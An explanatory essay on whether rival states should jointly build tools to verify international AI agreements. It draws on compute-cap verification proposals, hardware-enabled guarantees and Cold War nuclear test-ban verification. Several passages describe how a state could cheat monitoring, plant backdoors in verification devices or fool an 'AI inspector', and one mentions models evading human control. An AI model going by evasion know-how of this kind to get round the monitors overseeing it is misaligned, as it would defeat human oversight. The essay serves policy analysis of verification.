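# Should rival states jointly develop the tools to verify AI agreements?

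## What would be verified, and what it means to develop the tools jointly

In both arms control and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), verification means checking whether a party's claims about its own activities are true. For AI, these claims concern AI systems, the chips that run them, and training runs, which are the long computations in which a model learns from data. Proposals for international limits on AI rely heavily on verification. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of AI training, and they make verification a key part of the plan because the parties do not trust each other.

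In the simplest deal of that kind, Washington and Beijing would agree that nobody on their territory will train a model with more than a fixed amount of training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each government wants to keep the limit only if the other does, because a rival that secretly trained a larger model would gain the advantage that the honest side gave up. So each needs to know whether the other has exceeded the limit, but the evidence is on machines that sit in the other's data centers and run code the other treats as secret. Satellite photographs can show the building but not what the chips inside have computed.

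Most of the tools needed to verify an AI agreement do not exist yet, and the dispute is over whether rival states should build them separately or together. Supporters of joint work expect both sides to trust a tool that both helped to make. Opponents fear that the work would teach a rival how to cheat and expose sensitive information to it.

The literature uses two terms from computer security. The prover runs the data center and makes a claim, and the verifier checks that claim. In a treaty between the United States and China, each state would be both prover and verifier, so a government that demands a more intrusive device abroad would have to accept the same device at home. The verifier can also be a third party. In nuclear matters, the International Atomic Energy Agency is the verifier for many states, while the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly.

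Verification checks a specific claim about an AI system, while evaluation finds out something new about it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with training data. An evaluator takes a finished model and tries to discover what data its developer used. A verifier is given a model, a dataset and the claim that the model was trained on that dataset, and has only to confirm or refute the claim. In practice, an agreement can require both. If a treaty requires a model to score below some level on a test of dangerous skills, running the test is evaluation, and showing that the score belongs to the declared model rather than a less capable substitute is verification.

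### The four tasks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed breakdown of the problem. It is a working paper from the research organization RAND and had not been formally peer reviewed when it appeared. It covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months. Frontier development happens at that scale, and checks on smaller users would have to cover ordinary computer rooms and even consumer hardware.

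Within that scope, the owners and users of AI chips first declare, confidentially, which chips they hold and what they ran on them. The verifier then has four tasks:

1. Check that the declarations are correct, meaning that the prover really carried out the training or deployment it describes.
2. Check that the declared work complies. A developer can declare everything honestly and still break the rules, for instance by listing a dataset that contains prohibited biological sequences and hoping that nobody notices.
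3. Check that no undeclared work runs on declared chips.
4. Check that no undeclared chips exist in large numbers, whether in a hidden part of a known data center, at a secret site or scattered over many small ones.

Under the hypothetical cap on training compute, a cheater could understate the size of a declared run, hide a second run on machines whose owner reports other work, or train at a site the verifier doesn't know about. The first, third and fourth tasks address these forms of cheating, respectively. The second task is the easy one, since it only requires comparing the declared total with the cap.

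If all four claims are true, no large-scale violation can have taken place. But the verifier can establish each claim only with some probability, and a rational cheater will target the weakest check. Baker and colleagues therefore put the chance of catching a violation at roughly the lowest of the four detection probabilities. Even a chip that reports its workload flawlessly adds little to an agreement if the other side can hide a warehouse of chips that report nothing. Likewise, a joint research project on one tool strengthens the whole regime only if the tool improves whichever check is weakest at the time.

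The scheme has a small gap, because a prover could split a violation evenly between declared and undeclared chips and stay under the threshold for each. The paper suggests adding a buffer, for example by setting the threshold for each task at half the overall limit.

### Approaches, and what nobody has built yet

Baker and colleagues describe six approaches, which they call layers because each could in principle perform all four tasks alone. One relies on features inside the AI chip. Two rely on devices that technicians attach from outside. Network taps copy a sample of the data passing between chips, and analog sensors record physical quantities such as power draw. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies. The table shows how the approaches relate to the tasks.

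| Task | Features in the chip | Network taps | Analog sensors | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations are correct | The chip signs a certificate stating which code and data produced a result | Analysts compare sampled traffic with the declared work | Trusted chips run random segments of the declared work again (recomputation) | Staff report, or let slip, a false declaration |
| Declared work complies | Agreed tests run in a protected mode on the prover's own chips | Agreed tests run on separate, trusted chips | Agreed tests run on separate, trusted chips | As above |
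| No undeclared work on declared chips | Certificates cover everything the chip does | Unexplained traffic reveals extra work | Power use exceeds what the declared work needs | As above |
| No undeclared chips | Chips refuse work that breaks the rules, wherever they are | Inspectors trace chips from factory to destruction, or sealed servers refuse forbidden work | The same two options | As above |

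Verification uses several layers so that one can catch what another misses. If three independent layers each have an even chance of catching a given violation, all three will miss it with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one time in eight. This calculation requires full independence, and Baker and colleagues describe the layers as only "largely" independent. If several layers use a component from the same factory or design team, a flaw in it can make them all fail at once. The layers that rely on people also strengthen the technical ones, because anyone who wants to tamper with chips or sensors needs accomplices, who may talk.

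One idea outside the six is the AI inspector, a trusted AI system that reads the prover's secret files, gives a minimal answer such as "no breach" and then loses its memory of everything else. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, lists it as a candidate technology in a 2026 policy report, but warns that it would probably lead to an endless contest between those who fool such inspectors and those who fix them.

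Baker and colleagues, drawing partly on 18 interviews with experts, could outline a plausible way around every obstacle they identified, but these outlines are still far from working devices. They expect that a determined state could circumvent both the chip features and the attached devices until research makes substantial progress. The remaining work on the chips includes developing openly published and heavily vetted security circuits, and a method of establishing which model and code a chip ran even when the prover disguises them. The strongest network taps would require engineers to redesign proprietary networking hardware that sits next to the AI chip or in the same package. The sensor approach still lacks reliable tests for data and code that a prover has built to fool recomputation, as well as good estimates of how much power an honest workload should draw.

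The devices would also have to be manufactured. Keeping the margin of error small might require attaching one to every chip, and a forecast cited by Baker and colleagues put Nvidia's 2024 shipments of a single model, the H100, at 1.5 to 2 million. Using one sensor per rack of servers would require far fewer devices but would miss more undeclared work.

The approaches that rely on people are much closer to ready, but nobody knows how well they work. Frontier models have had many potential witnesses. The published credits list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But a state that meant to cheat would limit the secret to a small group of vetted people, and that group can shrink further as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

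An earlier survey, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), similarly concluded that the vast majority of the approaches need years of research before they can be used. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about agreements, because access can often substitute for technology. If a government lets inspectors into a data center, they can count the chips and mount cameras using existing technology. IFP argues that governments wanting a reliable deal today would probably have to rely on mass inspections or switch data centers off, and that an agreement to "pace" AI could turn into an agreement to stop it. On both accounts, some verification is possible now. Better tools would make it possible to forbid one kind of training without interrupting a data center's other work.

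### What counts as joint work

People who argue about whether rivals should develop these tools together often have quite different activities in mind. The five below range from the loosest cooperation to the closest.

Open publication is the least demanding way to develop the tools jointly. A team in one country releases its designs and code, and engineers in the other study them without any contact between the two groups. ZPrize, an industry-funded competition, is a similar example. It paid out over $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography, which proves that a computation ran as claimed without revealing anything else about it. According to IFP, the average speed-ups ranged from about twofold to elevenfold, and every entry is open source, so engineers in both China and the United States can use them.

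Setting common standards goes a step further. The parties agree on what a tool must measure and how precisely, and each then makes or buys its own. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, works this way. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the aircraft may carry only certified sensors with a resolution fixed in advance, and the observed country may inspect the plane before takeoff.

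In parallel development, each state runs its own program and shares some of the results, such as test data or reports of what failed. IFP's advice for the September 2026 US–China dialogue on AI fits this approach. IFP recommends that the two governments discuss which technologies they would use and in what settings, so that each can steer its domestic research accordingly.

In a closer form of joint work, each side attacks the other's prototypes. IFP has outlined a contest of this kind, although it is meant for national AI institutes and companies and is not proposed as a US–Chinese exercise. Each team would get full access to a small computing cluster of less than a megawatt and install verification equipment on it. The teams would then make mock agreements, for example to run finished models but train no new ones. Prizes would go to teams that break an agreement without being caught and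 to teams that prove another team's breach. IFP concedes that such a contest could not match what a leading intelligence service would attempt against a real treaty.

The closest form of joint development is building one device together, with a common design and engineers from both countries on the same project. Baker and colleagues mention this briefly. To keep spying functions out of attached devices, they suggest designs that are the same for all parties, as simple as possible, open source, mutually vetted "and perhaps jointly developed". The "perhaps" makes sense, because the other properties do not require a joint team. One state could design a simple device alone, publish everything and invite the other to take it apart. Anyone who argues for building the device together has to explain what a joint team would add to that process.

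Bucknall and colleagues, who rate verification as one of the less difficult areas for rivals to work on together, divide cooperation into coordination and collaboration. Coordination means that parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals "independently and in parallel". Their example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which 27 countries and the European Union affirmed shared intentions for AI but undertook no common project. Collaboration means that parties pursue shared goals jointly, as the American and British AI safety institutes did in a testing exercise that the paper gives as its example.

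On that definition, parallel development is coordination, while mutual attack and common construction are collaboration. Standards are hard to classify, because drafting one is joint work even if everything afterwards happens separately. Joint development in the strict sense covers only mutual attack and common construction, in which people from rival states design, build or test a tool together. Most of the disagreement is about these two, because they put a rival's engineers in the same laboratory, though publication and standards have critics as well.

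### The letter of July 2026 and the size of the field

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which IFP says has over 1,300 signatories. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the full text. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore ask Washington to back "an international effort" to create the technical means and the rules for controlling how fast automated AI research advances.

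Nolan (2026) stressed in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, her report for Fortune, that the workers do not ask any company to slow down now. Their statement also specifies no threshold, particular tool or partner country, and does not use the word "verification". It is still relevant to verification because of the problem it addresses. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down on its own, and that the labs want government-backed rules that let somebody check that a slowdown is really happening.

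"An international effort" could mean any of the five degrees of joint work, and the signatories would not all choose the same one. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collected some of their comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not sprawl. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would rather the labs design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Dean Ball of OpenAI, whom thezvi quotes, thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

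The signatories also don't speak for most of their colleagues. They make up about 4 percent of the combined workforce of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to a count that thezvi reproduces, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn. They do include Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. The letter is good evidence that senior people in the industry want the option of a coordinated slowdown, but it provides no evidence about how rivals should build that option.

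IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, and that is by "some optimistic measures". The number is rough, but if it is anywhere near right, the letter has more than twenty signatories for every person working on the tools it requests. A field that small has trouble staffing one serious attempt at each of the six approaches, let alone separate American and Chinese attempts plus the teams to attack them. This favors pooling the work, but it also means that a few new national programs could quickly ease the shortage without any cooperation.

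IFP recommends that the United States start by building the tools itself. Under its plan, an American consortium of government, industry and philanthropy would fund prototypes, set up test hardware and eventually coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data center. In a note to the plan, IFP acknowledges that US government involvement might make foreign governments trust the tools less, and says that ideally those governments would take part in the research or at least be able to observe it. But IFP thinks the tools are needed so urgently that speed probably matters more than international buy-in. Building alone saves time only if China would accept a finished American device sooner than the two countries could have built one together.

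## The argument that joint development creates trust

Bucknall and colleagues put the main case for joint development briefly: cooperation could increase mutual trust in the resulting tools, and with it the chance that states use them. They add that an agreement will probably depend on verifying the whole stack of hardware, software and procedures beneath it, so cooperation should begin as far down that stack as possible. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

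1. States will not accept serious limits on AI that they cannot verify.
2. A state will rely on a verification tool only if it knows that nobody has rigged it.
3. Taking part in a tool's development gives a state assurance that it could not get by inspecting the finished tool.
4. That extra assurance is worth the delay and the disclosure of information that joint work brings.

The argument needs all four premises. States would not need the tools if they were willing to sign limits they could not verify, and they would not need the shared laboratory if they could learn everything through inspection.

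### Agreements without verification

A state that holds back alone gives its rival an advantage, and Baker and colleagues add that it may not become much safer. If only one of two countries secures an AI system that could help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction, the terrorists can use the other country's. Baker and colleagues also write that by 2025 both American and Chinese lawmakers appeared to be retreating from ambitious AI rules for fear of losing ground to each other. IFP cites nuclear arms control as evidence that states "often" have to be able to verify an agreement before they will enter it.

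The Biological Weapons Convention is a large exception to this pattern. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, after 22 states had joined, including the United States and the Soviet Union. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no verification regime. Earlier proposals had provided for international inspections, but the Soviet Union would join only without them, and the United States and Britain gave way.

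Rivals did accept a sweeping ban that they could not check. But the United States had already ended its offensive biological weapons program in 1969, so the treaty committed it to giving up something it had decided it did not want. A cap on training compute would require both governments to limit something they want badly.

The Soviet Union also broke the ban. Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025) recounts how a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk exposed the secret Soviet program. Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat, while American intelligence suspected an accidental release from a military facility. The American suspicion was confirmed only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Between 1973 and 1992, a network called Biopreparat turned smallpox and Marburg viruses into weapons at sites that nominally developed vaccines.

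The premise that states need verification before they sign therefore holds only when the limits would make them give up a lot. States will sign limits they cannot verify if they have little to give up, and some of them will then cheat. A serious cap on AI training would require Washington and Beijing to give up a great deal, so the biological precedent gives little reason to think they would sign one without a way to verify it.

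The attempt to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention is a difficult case for supporters of joint work. Negotiators spent a decade on verification measures, but the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Adoption required consensus among the 56 participating countries. NTI reports that an American government review found 37 serious problems in the text. Officials concluded that inspections would compromise biodefense research and trade secrets and still fail to stop a determined proliferator. Other participants thought the draft was flawed but reasonable. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the convention covered 189 countries and still had no independent inspection body.

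The United States took part in those negotiations but found the result unacceptable. This is weak evidence about joint engineering, because the delegates were drafting inspection rules and a new administration made the final decision. But it does show that a government can help design a verification system and still decide that the system would reveal too much.

### Tools that somebody could have rigged

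A rigged device could harm either side. The verifier has to worry about a verification backdoor, a hidden flaw that lets whoever planted it fake compliance. The prover has to worry that a foreign device in its data center will spy on it or interfere with its chips.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss both dangers for a family of devices they call flexHEGs. A flexHEG is a security processor that sits with an AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. It can prove claims about how the chip is used, and some versions can block forbidden uses. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one bloc of countries designed the processor for everyone, that bloc could deliberately leave flaws in the part that licenses chips to operate and later use those flaws to restrict the other bloc's chips.

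They also cite the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. A Chinese official who remembers those cases has reason to doubt an American monitoring device even if it works exactly as claimed.

Still, a state can't be required to *know* that a tool is clean, because no inspection gives certainty. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors extensively test a small random sample of finished devices, for instance one in a thousand. Suppose a cheater slips *n* compromised devices into production and each device has a probability *p* of landing in the sample. The chance that the inspectors pick at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, that chance is about 63 percent for 1,000 compromised devices and over 99 percent for 5,000. For a single device it is only 0.1 percent,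 and one compromised device may be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the system. These figures also assume that inspectors recognize a compromised device when they test one.

A government can tolerate some doubt about one tool if it has other evidence, including from its own intelligence agencies. Some designs also require less trust because each bloc supplies its own overlapping components. The premise still holds to a degree, because the more an agreement depends on a single device, the surer both sides need to be about it.

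### What taking part adds to inspection

The argument depends most on the claim that participation gives a state something inspection cannot. Nearly everyone in the debate, including people who would rather build alone, agrees that a treaty needs verification and that verification needs trustworthy tools. These points support working together only if the claim about participation is true. The claim also determines whether the drawbacks of joint development are acceptable, because if participation adds nothing, no delay is justified.

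Aarne and Petrie make the best case that joint development creates trust. They expect the security hardware that chipmakers already sell to fall short, because commercial developers plan for weaker attackers and rush their products to market. Non-profit projects that publish their designs would avoid much of this, and Aarne and Petrie name OpenTitan, seL4 and Caliptra as promising examples. They worry that somebody could plant a flaw at the design stage and that later readers of the published design would fail to recognize it.

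A participant has a better chance of catching such a flaw. Any complex device involves many choices that look arbitrary to outsiders, such as the value of a constant or the position of a sensor. Participants can ask why their colleagues prefer one option to the alternatives, and object if the answer has nothing to do with the device's purpose, while someone who receives the finished design sees only the chosen option. In Aarne and Petrie's account, the group gradually settles on choices that no major participant suspects.

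But most of the protection here comes from requiring designers to justify every choice, and a single country could do that for a device it had designed alone. Aarne and Petrie concede that a detailed international review, with a justification for each decision, could probably settle concerns about subtle flaws, although "sufficiently suspicious states" might still insist on a new joint design. A joint team has two fairly narrow advantages over such a review. Its members can influence the design before anyone has committed to it, and they see the rejected options for themselves, while reviewers have to rely on an account that the designers may have tidied up.

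The case for joint development is rather weak for the code inside a verification device but strong for the enclosure that is supposed to keep intruders out. Engineers can check software, firmware and the logical design of a processor after the fact, in some cases with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. They have no comparable method for the enclosure. The science of physical tamper protection is less mature, and existing products may not withstand an attack by a state. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that close collaboration may be needed most on the enclosure.

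The main alternative to joint development is open-source work with bug bounties, which are cash rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a companion to Aarne and Petrie's report, says that for the devices to be trusted, they would have to be entirely open source, auditable and robust even against tampering by states. Publishing the design also opens it to countries that would never get a place on a US–Chinese team.

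Bucknall and colleagues also recommend open development with large bounties, but as a safeguard for joint projects, because helping to design a tool gives a partner a chance to plant a backdoor in it. A joint team would therefore still need outside reviewers, which weakens the claim that participation alone provides assurance.

Supporters of joint work can reply that open source leaves two gaps. First, an intelligence service that discovers a flaw may value it more than the bounty and keep quiet. Second, publishing a design doesn't show that the chip in the rack matches it. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers still have to solve the problem of comparing a scan of the physical chip with the published description. Joint oversight of factories would help with the second gap, and Aarne and Petrie propose keeping a representative of each major bloc at every production site. But states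 could arrange that for a device that one of them had designed alone, so it supports joint manufacturing checks more than joint design.

In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union accepted a technology it had no part in developing. Bucknall and colleagues note that the United States gave it the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Yet these locks protected a country's own weapons, so the Soviets did not have to rely on the locks for information about the Americans. The Joint Verification Experiment, in which the superpowers worked together on nuclear verification methods, is a closer parallel to AI verification.

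Joint development convinces the engineers who take part, but their government still has to believe them. In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a China Focus student prize essay, Yaqi Li observes that Chinese AI governance institutions are closer to the state than Western ones, which makes Western colleagues wonder whether a Chinese co-author is speaking independently. That closeness is a handicap for a joint scientific assessment, but it could be an advantage for a verification tool, since Beijing is more likely to believe engineers it already controls.

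### The parallel alternative

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) doubts that the two countries should aim for this kind of trust. Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of its own systems because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. The important decisions would be domestic, and binding agreements would be helpful but not essential.

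The two sides would still use the official dialogue and unofficial meetings of experts to warn each other about emerging threats and to share methods of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. Sheehan accepts that such exchanges can also help a rival build better AI, and he wants them to heavily favor safety. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to adopt it.

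He considers trust between the superpowers "both unrealistic and unnecessary" for this purpose. The talks would build confidence in how well the other side understands the technology and its dangers. An American official cannot take a Chinese counterpart's word that Beijing is testing for some risk, but over several meetings the official can often tell whether the counterpart has thought seriously about that risk. Without contact, each government will assume the other is racing ahead with no safeguards.

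This is a sensible program for measures that each country would want anyway, much as the United States wanted to get rid of its biological weapons before any treaty. It doesn't help much with a cap on training compute. A government may understand the dangers of a large training run and still start one in secret because it thinks it can manage them. Officials therefore can't infer from a rival's competence that it is keeping to the limit.

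Sheehan thinks that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach for now, and he admits that his approach may prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops. He disagrees with supporters of joint development mostly about timing. They can answer that the tools take years to build, so if the two governments wait until both want a binding limit, each will have only tools it built itself, which the other has no reason to trust.

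### What a rival could gain

Bucknall and 21 colleagues made the most systematic assessment of the harm disclosure could cause. They compared four areas of AI safety research in which rivals might cooperate and asked how far cooperation in each would expose a country to four risks.

Joint research risks advancing the global frontier of AI capabilities, since some safety techniques also make models more useful. A leading country may also fear that cooperation will help its rival more than itself. Joint work can expose secrets, for instance if a study of AI-assisted cyberattacks requires knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure. It can also allow a hostile partner to plant a backdoor or misuse shared equipment.

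| Research area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Opens a way to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

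Joint work on verification carries little risk of advancing AI capabilities because verification mostly confirms claims that somebody has already made. For example, a better method of proving how much compute a training run used does not improve anyone's model. Formal verification is a partial exception because it could reveal properties of a system that its developers did not know about, but rivals could leave it out of their joint work.

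The ratings for secrets and harm are higher because of hardware and backdoors. Engineers who build a mechanism into a chip may need deep knowledge of how the chip works, and inspectors who count chips in a data center may learn what security systems protect the center. Bucknall and colleagues consider devices that work independently of the chip's specification a partial remedy.

Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, get the lowest ratings throughout because they record what all parties already know. But governments sometimes use standards to favor their own industries. Bucknall and colleagues regard such misuse as the exception, but they mention telecommunications standards that Chinese actors pushed through an international body and then enforced on foreign companies in China.

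Infrastructure is less suitable for joint development because it has so many uses. A shared computing cluster can run safety experiments or train a harmful system, though partners would have a better chance of noticing misuse on shared machines. Evaluations are a problem because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model, and their methods can also improve the model. For example, asking a model to "think step by step" is useful in testing and also makes it better at many tasks. Tests for biological or cyber dangers can also require specialist knowledge that governments keep secret.

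These ratings are expert judgments backed by examples, not by data on past leaks or by experiments. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, so the table may not reflect how Beijing would see the risks. The categories are broad. "Verification" includes watermarks for AI-generated images as well as chip hardware, and joint work on chips alone would presumably score worse on secrecy. The ratings also don't distinguish exchanging published papers from working in a shared laboratory, where a rival would learn far more.

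Bucknall and colleagues also chose not to investigate the specific benefits of cooperation in each area, so they did not test their suggestion that joint work could build trust. Their assessment supports the claim that verification is less dangerous for rivals to cooperate on than shared infrastructure or evaluations, but it cannot show that the trust gained would be worth the secrets lost. Fear of losing secrets was among the reasons the United States gave for rejecting the biological weapons protocol.

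### Speed against acceptance

Joint projects can also be slow. The fusion reactor ITER, whose cost rival powers share, is nine years behind schedule, and Bucknall and colleagues note that private startups are on track to overtake it. A monitoring device is a much smaller project than a reactor, but the states developing it would have some of the same arguments over who builds what.

IFP prefers speed over foreign involvement because the tools might be needed soon. Its report cites OpenAI's target of a "true automated researcher" by March 2028 and a January 2026 prediction by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successors. If those dates are right, a five-year joint project would deliver its device too late. The report also cites a simple forecast by the research organization METR that AI will have automated over 99 percent of AI research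 tasks by 2032, which would leave more time.

Some uses of the tools wouldn't need China's approval. IFP suggests that AI companies could verify to one another that none of them trains models on research into making viruses more dangerous. If the first customers are American companies, China's trust in the equipment hardly matters.

Joint development could give a treaty a trusted device sooner, if vetting a foreign one would take longer than the extra time needed to work together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States could build a device alone in two years and a joint project would take four. If China needed three years to satisfy itself that the American device was clean, the joint project would finish first. If China needed only one year, building alone would be faster. Vetting should be quick for published software and slow for a tamper-proof enclosure, if Aarne and Petrie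 are right about which parts outsiders can check.

The choice may also be less stark than it looks. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to adopt a "better-than-nothing" standard based on existing technology first, and then work on a permanent one. They doubt that improvised early devices would stay acceptable for long, because worries about possible attacks would grow. IFP wants the international network of AI institutes to work with other countries with similar institutes, such as China, to harmonize verification techniques.

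Both positions would allow the United States to start at once on software, power meters and test hardware while inviting Chinese engineers to help design the enclosure. Leaving the enclosure until later would be riskier, because a government that came to distrust it might have to replace it on every chip the agreement covers.

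## What joint research on nuclear verification achieved

Nuclear arms control is the best available test of the claim that joint work creates trust, and its record is mixed. Between the 1970s and the 2000s, scientists from rival states repeatedly worked together on verification methods, and treaties followed some of those projects. Bucknall and colleagues say the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 "facilitated progress on arms control agreements", but in the best-known cases the two sides did not build a shared device.

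### Seismic stations near the test sites

An underground nuclear explosion sends out seismic waves that instruments on other continents can record. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), the Soviet Union refused an American demand for up to five inspections a year at the sites of suspicious tremors. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited each underground test to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they observed the limit, but the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, and some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough.

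The doubt concerned a correction term. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the formula that turns a seismic reading into a yield:

magnitude = A + B log(yield) + bias correction

The constants A and B come from past explosions of known size, mostly in Nevada. Hot rock under Nevada absorbs much of the seismic energy, while the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan lets it through, so a Soviet explosion looks larger than an American one of the same size. The error can be large. For a 1965 test in Alaska with a yield of 80 kilotons, the Nevada formula gave 300.

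In 1977 the scientific panel of the US Air Force's monitoring center accepted that readings of Soviet tests needed a correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested. Van der Vink and Paine blame this choice for repeated US accusations between 1981 and 1990 that the Soviet Union had "likely" broken the 150-kiloton limit.

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the Kazakh test site and three around the one in Nevada. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes the work. Seismologists from three American universities and the Soviet Institute of Physics of the Earth opened the first station on July 9, 1986. They placed instruments in boreholes 70 to 100 meters deep to avoid noise at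 the surface. Soviet staff were to live at the Kazakh sites, with Americans visiting from time to time. Private foundations paid most of the American costs.

The stations recorded background noise and how well the local rock carried seismic waves. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), who all took part in the events they describe, write in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* that the team also set off chemical explosions near the test sites to calibrate for the rock beneath them. Such data reduces the uncertainty in the bias correction. The Soviet Union gave up some secrecy about a closed region but revealed nothing about its warheads.

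The stations impressed Congress more than the White House. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same, but the Senate did not agree. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 more stations in the Soviet Union. Van der Vink and Paine report that the White House rejected the idea while criticizing seismologists for having no data from there.

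The instruments were mostly American commercial models, and the American team had built the data system, so the Soviet partners contributed little to the design. They provided access to Soviet territory, which American seismologists had lacked. The project is good evidence that a rival's permission to take measurements inside its territory changes opinions in other countries, but weak evidence for designing equipment together.

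### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration wanted to replace remote seismology with an American method called CORRTEX, which measures a test from close by. Technicians drill a second hole about ten meters from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable. Recorders track how fast the cable shortens, which gives the speed of the shock wave. Analysts then estimate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock.

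In 1987, specialists from American and Soviet nuclear weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help diplomats resolve the dispute over verification. They settled on an experiment in which each side would measure one explosion in each country. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* calls it the first opportunity for scientists from the rival laboratories to work together. The United States set off its explosion in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and the Soviet Union set off the other in Kazakhstan on September 14.

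The first result embarrassed the Americans. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX had measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit. TASS, the Soviet news agency, said that Soviet seismometers far from the site had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The CORRTEX reading did not prove a violation. The American government claimed only that the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so a true yield of 140 kilotons could easily produce a reading of 160.

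Officials usually gave remote seismology an uncertainty factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test could therefore be twice the legal limit and still appear legal. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test would have less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and the same chance of appearing to exceed 600. A government planning to cheat cannot control whether the estimate comes out too high or too low.

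Combining several kinds of seismic wave also reduces the error. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is K^(1/√Z). Three methods with a factor of two therefore give a combined factor of about 1.5. Some of these waves are weak at a distance, which is one reason to want stations inside the country being monitored. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismology. Near the limit, misjudging the distance between bomb and cable by one meter changes the CORRTEX estimate by about 50 kilotons. CORRTEX also cannot detect a secret test, because crews have to prepare it before the explosion.

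The two governments disclosed more in this project than the seismologists had. Each let the other's weapons scientists onto its test site, and the Soviet Union shared the yields of five earlier tests. *Interview with Troy Wade* (UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, 2004) records that both delegations included intelligence agents. The American government then refused to publish the Soviet yields, even though Moscow had reportedly agreed to their release, so independent seismologists could not use them to check their own methods.

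After the experiments, the two governments agreed on a verification protocol dated June 1, 1990. It gives the "Verifying Party" rights to monitor the other side's tests and provides for both seismic monitoring and the close-in method. The Senate consented in September 1990, and ratification took place on December 11. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the success of the experiments "led to the ratification".

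Van der Vink and Paine think the dispute over measurement was largely an excuse. They argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to keep testing, and that arguing about a 150-kiloton limit let them avoid talks on a complete ban. They quote Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post in 1988, as writing that officials who hoped to slow a test ban regarded CORRTEX's limitations "as virtues", because working on a method that was useless for a complete ban would delay one. Paine was not neutral, since he worked for NRDC and had helped draft test-ban legislation as a congressional aide, but Gaffney was on the opposing side and described the same motive.

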